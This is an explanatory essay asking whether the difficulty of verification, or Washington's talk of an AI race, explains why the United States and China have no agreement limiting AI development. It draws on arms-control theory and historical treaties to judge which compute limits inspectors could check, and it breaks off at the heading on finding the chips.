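# Does the difficulty of verification explain why the United States and China have no agreement limiting AI development?

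## What is missing between the United States and China on AI risk, and what are the rival explanations?

The United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the world, and as of December 2026 they have no agreement that limits how far or how fast either may develop them. A number of researchers have called for one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe what could go wrong without restraint: the country that starts a race could lose it, the competition could tip into war, and humans could lose control of systems far more intelligent than themselves. Their worry centres on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and on superintelligence, which would go far beyond that. (The Trump administration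 uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI of every kind, so the term turns up in official statements that have nothing so exotic in view.)

Governments can respond to a shared danger in three ways. They can issue a declaration, which is a public statement of principle or intent with no means of checking compliance. They can adopt confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, notifications or exchanges of information, which lower the risk that one side misjudges the other but don't restrict what either side builds. Or they can accept limits, which for AI development means committing not to build or train certain systems. One such limit is a cap on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

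The United States and China now have thin declarations and confidence-building measures on AI, but no agreed limits on its development. They made a narrow declaration on nuclear weapons in 2024 and a broader one in November 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The confidence-building measures date from Xi's visit to Washington in September, and consist of a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments'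 texts, which match almost word for word except that one calls the subject SI and the other AI. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The dialogue comes "without a commitment to slow AI development", according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

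Most of the argument about why the two countries have no agreement limiting AI development depends on two more terms, monitoring and verification. Suppose two neighbours share a well and agree, in a dry summer, that neither will draw more than 200 litres a day. Monitoring is collecting evidence on whether they keep to the limit. It can be unilateral, as when one neighbour looks over the fence and notices a sprinkler, or cooperative, as when each lets the other read the water meter. States use satellites, spies and intercepts for unilateral monitoring, and inspections and shared records for cooperative monitoring. Verification includes both gathering the evidence and judging it, such as deciding whether a reading of 210 means cheating, a leaky tap or a bad meter. The neighbours would not need to read a meter if they had only declared that water is precious or promised to phone if the pump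 broke. An unverified commitment is a promise between states, whether a declaration or a full treaty, with no agreed means of checking compliance.

### The race-framing explanation

One proposed explanation is the way people in Washington talk about AI. The most persistent advocate of this view is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge. In his chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, he argues that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and to a significant degree still is one. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West, often from people who stand to gain from it. The race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies.

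"When the Chips Are Down", an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces the story of an AI race with China through American politics. Much of its evidence also appears in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by one of the co-authors in Transformer. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way, and argued that this justified billions in public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, warned that restricting American firms would let Chinese ones pull ahead. When California considered SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made companies safety-test powerful models before release, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen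 Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House's AI strategy, mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts in the same period.

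That is good evidence that companies pushed the story and profited from it. It is harder to establish whether the story drove policy. The best evidence that it did is a January 2025 Axios report, based on background conversations with senior Biden officials, that they had calculated every move to keep China from getting there first. But American alarm began in 2017 with a real plan by China's State Council to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and Transformer acknowledges that some who spread the alarm believed it. The companies also wanted opposite policies. Anthropic argued for tighter controls on chip exports so that China would not build powerful AI first, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Since the story was used to support both policies, officials may sometimes have used it to justify decisions they would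 have made anyway.

The other half of the case is that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI", as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded in The Wire China in 2025. Most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, the top leadership had not made it a national target, and there was no sign of a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The government had not moved to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state-led attempt would require. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese firms whose leaders do talk about AGI, had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The state's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, aims to spread AI applications through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 calls only for exploring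 "development paths" for general AI.

Arbel and Tokson (2026) explain in *The AI Race Isn't Real* how talk of an AI race could stop the two governments from signing an agreement. If the only question is who finishes first, then shared safety standards, slower development and agreements on military AI are all inconceivable, because each looks like a way of losing. Talk of a race can also make itself true, because each country reads the other's spending as hostile intent and spends more, which then serves as proof that the race was real.

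A few anecdotes show that framing AI as a race has made cooperation politically harder, though they don't show that anyone abandoned a particular agreement because of it. The Action Plan, released during an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, opens by describing the United States as in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant remarked that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation at a panel with two Chinese scientists, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Bessent wrote at the time that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard.

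Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke grant that there are other obstacles and claim only that there is far more scope for cooperation than people often understand. The full race-framing explanation is a stronger claim, that agreements are absent *because* companies and officials presented AI as a national security race that one side must win.

Some of the evidence on China has become outdated since 2025, but the evidence on its government mostly holds. Kyle Chan, a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were running several other AI races, including one over efficiency. In September, *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described a leadership preoccupied with adoption and state control. In October, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

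Talk of an AI race is no longer almost entirely Western. *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'* (Zhou, 2026) reported an academic's warning that China must not lose the contest. Chinese companies have also moved toward AI that improves itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of Chinese discussion up to late November, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) "a very plain idea". The same post describes an article published days before the Shenzhen meeting in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, which warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language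 on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers think it expresses the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy.

Now that Chinese labs openly pursue self-improving AI, the race is more real than it was in 2025. But the Party's worry about losing control of AI gives it more reason than before to want limits, so Chinese indifference is a less plausible explanation for their absence.

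### The verification explanation

The verification explanation is that the United States and China have not agreed to limits because neither government could have checked the other's compliance on acceptable terms. Their distrust comes from what the technology lets each side hide, so it would persist even if Washington changed its tone completely. On this view, the race framing would not have mattered much, even if the race-framing case is entirely right about the companies and Beijing.

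After Xi and President Biden discussed AI in San Francisco in late 2023, Gordon Chang, a China analyst at the Gatestone Institute, told Fox News that any deal would be "unenforceable". Compliance would require the ability to monitor military software, he said, and neither country would be likely to agree to that. Chang had other reasons for opposing a deal, including that the United States would give up an advantage while China caught up, but his point about monitoring does not depend on this race argument.

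People who think the race is a mistake raise the same difficulty. Rendall and colleagues, who want Washington to stop provoking a race, say a key issue is whether restrictions on superintelligence would be verifiable and, if so, whether states would accept the monitoring. They note that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". A satellite photograph can show a missile silo, but not what the computers inside a data centre are working on. Closer access might settle that, but it would expose secrets a rival could exploit, so even an honest government has a reason to refuse it. Rendall and colleagues add that as algorithms improve, developers will probably be able to reach superintelligence on widely available hardware, and that a limit inspectors could check today might then become uncheckable.

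The verification explanation is strongest when both governments sincerely want restraint. In a made-up example, each government values the outcomes at 10 if both hold back, 8 if it races while the other holds back, 4 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Neither has a motive to cheat on a partner that keeps its word, since 10 beats 8. But each has to guess what the other is doing. If *p* is the probability that the other keeps its word, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so holding back is better only when *p* is above two thirds. If each government puts the chance at 60 per cent, both will race and end up with 4 when they could have had 10. They race because they lack evidence about each other, not because of greed or lobbying, and monitoring is the obvious way to get that evidence.

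The example assumes that both governments wanted a limit, which is in doubt. If one of them did not, the lack of a way to check compliance would be real but would not explain why there is no agreement, because the talks would never have reached the question of verification.

### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations come apart once declarations, confidence-building measures and limits are taken separately.

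| Class of measure | If verification is the obstacle | If race framing is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Common, since nobody has to check them | Scarce while the race story dominates; they recover when the politics change |
| Confidence-building measures | Common, since they leave capability alone | Scarce for the same reason, with the same recovery |
| Limits on AI development | Absent until checking becomes possible at an acceptable cost, whatever the politics | Absent while the race story dominates; open to negotiation when the politics change |

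People argue about the bottom row, but so far it has been the least informative, because both explanations predict no limits. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw "little sign of an AI arms control agreement" in June, which fits either. Measures that need no verification, such as hotlines and declarations, are more informative. If they were scarce during the years of loud race talk, the difficulty of verification cannot be the reason. If a change in the politics brought hotlines and declarations but never limits, that would favour the verification explanation. If it brought serious negotiation over limits, with the means of checking no better than before, that would favour the framing explanation.

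Neither explanation fully fits the events of autumn 2026. As the verification explanation predicts, the two countries adopted measures that needed little verification but no limits. However, they did so only after the politics had softened. In spring, Bessent had treated foreign influence over AI standards as the real danger. By November he was telling a New York audience that the new dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yet talk of a race continued. In the same interview in which he described the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead. Earlier that week, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. A declaration, at least, can therefore coexist with talk of a race, which counts against the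 strictest version of the framing view.

Trump's statements count against the verification explanation. In September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, a reason unrelated to checking on China. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen Trump opposed global rules while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. The next day Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" with Xi. Leaders' stated reasons are weak evidence at best, and these changed within a day.

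Both explanations can be true at once, and the problem each describes may worsen the other. Suppose a lobbying campaign persuades officials in the two cautious governments described earlier that coming second means subjugation. For each government, the value of holding back while the other races falls from 0 to −20. Each must now be about 92 per cent confident that the other will hold back before it does so itself, up from two thirds. Inspections that would have been good enough before the campaign no longer are, so an official who then says that the other side's compliance cannot be adequately verified is telling the truth.

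Other explanations besides these two include US controls on chip exports and hostility to China in Congress. Some analysts point to how the two governments are organised. At the first US–China meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists this mismatch among the problems a new dialogue has to fix. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes it to different purposes, with Beijing seeing the talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship and Washington treating them as a specialised channel for managing risk. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that an endorsement by the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless both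 countries have agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up.

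## Why might a state refuse the inspections that would prove its compliance?

Fear of cheating is the usual explanation for why rivals rarely agree to limit their weapons, but it is incomplete, because a government that intends to comply could prove it by admitting inspectors. Enough inspections would quickly expose any cheating, so neither side would have to rely on trust. Yet governments often refuse them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes this refusal to a transparency–security trade-off, in which the access that proves compliance also reveals secrets a rival could exploit. For example, an inspector who visits a base to check for banned missiles also learns where its guards stand and what other weapons it holds, all of which would help in an attack.

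### How much detection a deal needs

The model has two states, A and B, in a dispute that lasts many periods. B can try to build a new weapon in secret. A can respond by attacking or by arming too, and either response is expensive for both states. They could avoid that expense with a deal in which B does not build the weapon and A gives B better terms in the dispute in return. If A catches B cheating, A withdraws those terms.

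Suppose the deal lets no inspectors in, so that A has only its satellites, spies and intercepts. Such a deal can work if, and only if,

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

where:

- δ is how much a state values the next period compared with this one (1 would mean equally);
- λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon;
- τ is the chance that A detects a period of secret work that has not yet produced the weapon;
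- S is the surplus, meaning everything the two states together save by having a deal;
- k is what one period of secret work costs B;
- W is what the future is worth to B once it has the weapon;
- V is what the future is worth to B if the deal collapses before it has the weapon, so that W − V is the gain from successful cheating.

The left-hand side is what B risks by cheating for one period. S is the most that A could offer as a reward. B loses it if the work succeeds, because B then reveals the weapon to gain leverage and the deal ends. B also loses it if the work fails and A notices the attempt. The right-hand side is what B can expect to gain, minus the cost of the work.

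With δ = 0.95, λ = 0.2, k = 0.1, S = 2 and a gain from successful cheating of 6, the right-hand side is 1.04, and the deal holds only if τ is at least about 0.43. Raising the gain to 7 raises the required τ to about 0.56. If the gain stays at 6 but λ rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the required τ is about 0.78, because B has a better chance of finishing before anyone notices. The example holds S and V fixed, although in the paper both depend on the other quantities, so it shows the direction of each effect but not its size. A country with an advanced nuclear industry therefore needs closer watching than one without. A limit of zero warheads also needs closer watching than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden bombs would change much more.

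If A's satellites and spies fall short of the required τ, B can raise τ by admitting inspectors. Suppose A could learn nothing from inspections except whether B was arming. Coe and Vaynman prove that some level of inspection, short of perfect, would then always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. This holds even for a decisive weapon, because if A sees the cheating immediately, a broken deal leaves both states where they would have been without one, with B arming quickly and A responding as best it can. Both have also saved money in the meantime. On this theory, the power of a technology is not enough to explain why nobody has agreed to limit it.

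A also learns other things from real inspections, which limits how much inspection B can accept. If A learns enough to make an attack or a rival build-up attractive, it will prefer using that knowledge to keeping the deal, and B, foreseeing this, will refuse the inspections. Formally, no terms can satisfy both states if what A could get by acting on what its inspectors have learnt, plus what B could get by expelling them and then arming, exceeds the total value the states have to share. A could get more as B becomes more open, so there is a limit to how open B can safely be.

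Suppose that ceiling is a τ of 0.50. When the gain from cheating is 6, any level of inspection that gives a τ between 0.43 and 0.50 satisfies both states. When the gain is 7, A needs at least 0.56 and B can't safely go above 0.50, so no level of inspection satisfies both. A more valuable weapon also makes it more attractive for B to expel the inspectors and build it, so the ceiling falls as A's requirement rises. B's uncertainty about what A would do with the information is enough to make the talks fail, even if neither government is planning a war.

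The severity of the trade-off depends on what is near the thing inspectors need to see. Inspectors checking a ban on producing nuclear material would visit reactors and enrichment plants, which are large, few and slow. They would have to visit many military bases to check a ban on turning that material into bombs, because the work is small, quick and easy to pass off as testing ordinary explosives. The severity also depends on the country. Inspectors learn a great deal in a secretive state whose army runs the sites, but little that a rival could not already read where a free press covers the government and private firms own the sites. An appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* extends the model to two states that can both arm. In that version, a trade-off that is too severe for either state rules out a deal.

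### Iraq, battleships and missile silos

Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors between 1990 and 2003, even when its weapons programmes were inactive. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute the obstruction to the sites the inspectors wanted to visit, which were also important to Saddam Hussein's security. The Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes, also protected Saddam, and the palaces that were big enough to hide weapons work were also where he lived. Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed was to a site of this kind. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. On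 captured recordings, Saddam's officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

Without inspections, Washington had little information about Iraq's weapons. It had missed much of the country's nuclear programme before the Gulf War, and learnt of later concealment only because Saddam's son-in-law defected. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. That is hard to establish, since a government already trying to remove Saddam might have found another reason for war. But the case does show that a state can refuse inspections when it is complying, and that its rival can easily misread the refusal.

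By contrast, the naval powers of the 1920s did not need inspectors. The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 limited the size, total tonnage and gun calibre of large warships without providing for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard where spies and journalists could see it. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring guns. Small breaches of the tonnage limits might have escaped notice, but officials judged that these would not matter much. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, also attributes the absence of inspections to governments' belief that hiding a naval build-up was infeasible.

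The same powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces, but reached no agreement. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could call up trained men in weeks. France said it would need inspections. The Allies had already supervised disarmament in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, and both British and French officials believed that this had worked. But Britain refused to allow inspectors at home because they would have discovered its shortages. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. If they had found out, France in particular might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. American officials worried that inspections would teach Japan too much about the defences of the Philippines.

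The appendix finds little support in conference transcripts and internal British and American papers for the idea that governments limited battleships because they saw them as offensive weapons. Each country tended to describe the weapons it relied on as defensive. The naval treaties, which were possible because the limits were easy to check, held down spending on large warships for more than a decade, until political changes in Germany and Japan led both to abandon them.

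SALT I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, resembled a proposal that had failed eight years earlier. In 1964 the Americans suggested freezing missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive inspections on each other's territory. Moscow refused the inspections. Coe and Vaynman show from government records that American officials privately decided they could not accept them either, since a Soviet inspector checking re-entry vehicles might learn how American warheads worked. By the time of SALT I, both countries had good photographic satellites, and Washington dropped its demand for inspections. The satellites could photograph silos and submarines but not the missiles inside them, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), under some of their treaties the two countries tracked each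 other's ready-to-use weapons with only satellites and, presumably, spies.

The comparison is imperfect because Moscow had another reason to reject the freeze, which would have locked in an American lead. But the records leave little doubt that officials on both sides thought about the trade-off. In a 1951 study of disarmament proposals, the CIA noted that more thorough inspections would leave less room for Soviet concealment but carry a greater risk of exposing American secrets. It expected the Soviets to "gain heavily" on atomic research. In 1959 the Soviet Union accepted inspections under the Antarctic Treaty, where they posed no threat to its military secrets, so it can't have opposed inspection on principle. In 1984, when the Defense Department wanted a chemical weapons treaty to open every military and government site to inspection, the State Department, the Joint Chiefs and the intelligence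 agencies objected that the Soviets could get into unrelated facilities just by filing a complaint. The eventual Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections" on demand, but nobody has ever conducted one, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

According to the appendix, governments should also not be taken at their word about inspections. Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and that Washington would then look more reasonable. So a record of one side demanding inspections and the other refusing does not show that inspections were the real obstacle to an agreement.

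Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the rivalries in which a severe trade-off sometimes arose, not the share of spending that the trade-off caused. The severity of a trade-off is also difficult to measure except by what governments thought at the time, and they can change their minds, as Soviet leaders did before the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The theory is most convincing where the same governments, in the same years, limited weapons they could see, such as battleships, and failed to limit those they could not, such as aircraft.

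### Why some technologies are harder to limit

In 2023 Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, asked which features of a technology make the trade-off severe. Almost everything armies use has some peaceful counterpart, so calling a technology "dual use" explains very little, and they break the idea into two parts. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like commercial ones. The harder it is to tell, the closer inspectors have to get. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more an inspector will learn about matters outside the agreement, and the more harm each inspection does.

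They then rated 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, from early firearms to hypersonic vehicles. Some changed character over time and count as more than one case, so there are 29 cases in all.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Few obstacles to a deal. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Inspections are risky, but watching from outside is often enough. |
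| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Deals need close inspection, which states can often tolerate. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since 1970. The "dead zone". |

Nuclear technology shows why integration matters. A plant that enriches fuel for a power station can also make material for a bomb, so verifying how it is used requires inspection. But governments keep nuclear plants separate from most other activities, so an inspector who sees an entire plant learns almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their reactors, but they did not suggest that the inspectors would learn anything about the army.

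In eight of the sixteen cases at the top right, states agreed to limits without cooperative monitoring. The eight are warships, non-strategic submarines, strategic air defences, conventional explosives, modern firearms, machine guns, laser weapons and early drones. Since outsiders could recognise the military version, each side could rely on its own intelligence services and never had to decide whether to let inspectors in.

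In the dead zone, an outsider must get close to learn anything, and getting close reveals too much. Anti-satellite weapons are the best example. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In talks that began in 1978, the Soviets kept asking to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans could find no way to prove that it was not one. The Reagan administration later told Congress that inspections might settle such questions but would disclose too much about American military and civilian satellites. The timing makes the case persuasive. In June 1979, while the satellite talks were making little progress, the same two governments signed SALT II, which limited missiles. In 1987 they signed the INF Treaty, and another round of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. The political climate was the same for both subjects, so it can't explain why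 only the missile talks succeeded.

Biotechnology is the only dead-zone technology with an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe count the convention as support for their theory because it has serious verification problems. But the superpowers signed it, so the dead zone can't prevent every kind of agreement.

How easy a technology is to check can also change. In the early 1960s American analysts could see Soviet launch sites but could not tell military rockets from space rockets, since both used the same boosters and pads. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos at isolated sites, while the space rockets had grown larger and stayed on their well-known pads. This separation offers an explanation of SALT I other than better satellites, though both explanations depend on what one country could learn about another from outside. A government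 can therefore make its own forces easier or harder to check by choosing where to put them.

The dataset has limits. Vaynman and Volpe assigned the "high" and "low" ratings themselves, and five cases are not many to support a rule about the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe present technology as one of several influences and expect politics to matter most where the technology poses few problems.

### Are AI data centres in the dead zone?

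Vaynman and Volpe conclude by predicting that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". A military AI system will probably look just like a civilian one because the difference lies in its code, so an inspector would need access to the system's inner workings to tell which it is. But armed forces and companies will use AI in so many other products that even limited access could expose weaknesses in systems far outside the agreement. CISAC's *Dual Use Deception* (2024), a notice for a talk they gave at Stanford, also places AI foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products, in the dead zone. It suggests focusing instead on how AI changes existing weapons, which governments have a better chance of limiting.

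Vaynman and Volpe's forecast about AI extends a pattern they found in 24 other technologies. Their data leaves out AI because it covers only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. Extending the pattern is reasonable, but whether it holds depends on what an agreement would limit. Their argument in the 2023 article is about military AI systems, such as the software that picks a drone's targets, and it is strong there. Two drones can look identical and differ only in a file, which a government could change an hour after the inspectors left. The Oxford report also describes rules for military and intelligence uses as "dramatically harder" to verify than rules for civilian ones.

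For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe advise regulating what states do with them instead of what they build or own. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 took this approach when it banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession, since use on a battlefield is hard to conceal. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that other states can then respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a drone attack, but it is much less so for the loss of control over a superintelligent system, after which nobody might be able to respond. Other states also cannot observe all behaviour. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI, as Bessent described it, regulates behaviour by requiring a human to take part in the decision, but a strike that an officer approved looks the same from outside as one that software launched alone.

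The argument about hidden code applies less fully to a cap on training compute than to a rule about military software. The largest training runs use thousands of advanced chips in buildings that need a great deal of power and cooling. If the cap applied to every large run, whoever ordered it, an inspector would not have to find out whether a model was military. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility for the 1920s, when the powers could have banned all motor vehicles. Spies could have checked that ban without having to tell army trucks from farm trucks. But it would have harmed the civilian economy, an effect that Coe and Vaynman say their model does not capture.

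In the model, building weapons only costs money, so stopping saves money on both sides. Training a large AI model also costs money, but it brings in revenue, scientific results and better products. If those benefits exceed the expense, the cost k in the inequality becomes negative. If k in the earlier example is −0.5 instead of 0.1, and the gain from cheating is still 6, the required τ rises from 0.43 to about 0.83. The surplus S would probably shrink as well, because a deal would now mean giving something up. It also no longer follows that a deal is always possible when inspections expose no secrets. Part of the difficulty of limiting AI may therefore have little to do with inspections, because the two governments would be giving up much more than governments did when they agreed to build fewer battleships.

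An agreement is easier to verify if both governments think a race would be very dangerous. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give, but they make an exception for superintelligence. A project to build it would need the very largest data centres, which should make it distinguishable from most civilian work, and the economy can't depend on a system that does not yet exist. They also argue that a race would be so dangerous, through war or loss of control, that even imperfect checks would be enough. The inequality supports this last argument, since doubling S from 2 to 4, with everything else as it was at first, cuts the required τ from 0.43 to about 0.09. Two governments that both believed a race could destroy them could make do with quite poor monitoring, but without that belief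 they would need much better monitoring of the same technology.

The claim that a superintelligence project would be distinguishable from other AI work is weaker. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence by training successive general models, many of which they sell, so a data centre used for such a project may also be an ordinary commercial one. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that control would become harder if developers could spread a training run over many sites or get the same result with less computation. *Verification for International AI Governance* assumes that developers can do both, and notes that Google has already trained one of its Gemini models across several data centres.

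*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the two theories to an imagined rule under which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a certain size. Daley places data centres "uneasily" between missile silos and biotechnology. They are large and fixed, like silos, but a single cluster may serve ordinary customers and an intelligence agency on the same day, much as a fermenter can brew beer or grow a pathogen. To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might need to know how many chips the site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The monitor could then work out how fast the country can mobilise computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading company organises its research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) adds that inspectors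 who came only to count computing power could learn what security systems protect it.

In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, a large data centre is fairly easy to recognise and has many uses, which puts it nearer to warships than to the dead zone. But anyone who could see a battleship could see roughly what the treaty limited, whereas satellite images don't show how much of a data centre's power goes into one training run. A limit on the total size of data centres might therefore work as SALT I did, by restricting what is visible from outside, but it would also restrict every ordinary use of the same buildings. A limit on training runs would do less harm to the economy but would require access to the inside.

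That access would expose different things in the two countries. In the United States, the companies that own the data centres would mainly worry about trade secrets, and they have political influence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for this reason. China is the more closed society, so on Coe and Vaynman's account it has more to lose from inspections and the United States needs them more. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. It expects that American courts would hold American firms to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that its own members ignored it. The paper compares this to Germany's conduct under the Treaty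 of Versailles. But the British and French officials who supervised German disarmament thought the inspections worked, and the British worried about what would happen as they ended. Their experience gives reason to distrust a treaty without inspections, but little reason to reject one that includes them.

Governments can ease the trade-off before negotiations start. *The Manhattan Trap* and the Oxford report both recommend keeping large AI training sites apart from military computing and other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors could one day enter without seeing either. Isolated silos did roughly the same for missiles. Governments would have to plan this separation before building the sites, because a government that has mixed its military and commercial computing will later have a genuine reason to keep inspectors out.

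The other way to soften it is to build monitoring tools that report only whether a state is complying. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules on AI credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. Daley thinks this is the right aim, but regards it as conjecture that such tools would hold up against a hostile government. Better AI would help inspectors spot a forbidden training run, but also infer other things from the same records. Inspectors who combined even a simple log of chip use with satellite images, power consumption and job advertisements might work out when a laboratory plans its next model. A state deciding whether to hand over such a log has to consider what a rival's AI could learn from it in five years, as well as what the rival could learn today.

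## Which limits on AI development could be checked with the tools of 2026?

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither country would use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train any one AI model. Inspectors would have to find out where each country keeps its advanced AI chips, what those chips are running, and whether anyone has hidden a large training run or split it into pieces. Both governments would also have to keep reviewing the limit, because developers learn to train better models with the same amount of computation.

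Nvidia's H100, the chip that researchers often use as a unit of measurement, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that over a long training run. At that sustained speed, a run reaches the cap after about 2.9 million chip-days, for example 29,000 chips working for 100 days. Those chips would draw roughly 29 megawatts (MW), so a site that held them all would need a large cooling plant. But the run would use only a small share of a leading AI country's computing capacity. Ten million H100s provide a billion chip-days every 100 days, of which the forbidden run would take up 0.3 per cent.

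Existing rules avoid the difficulty of verification by relying on what developers report. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent way to check the figures companies report. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. Two rival countries would hardly accept self-reporting from each other.

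### Finding the chips

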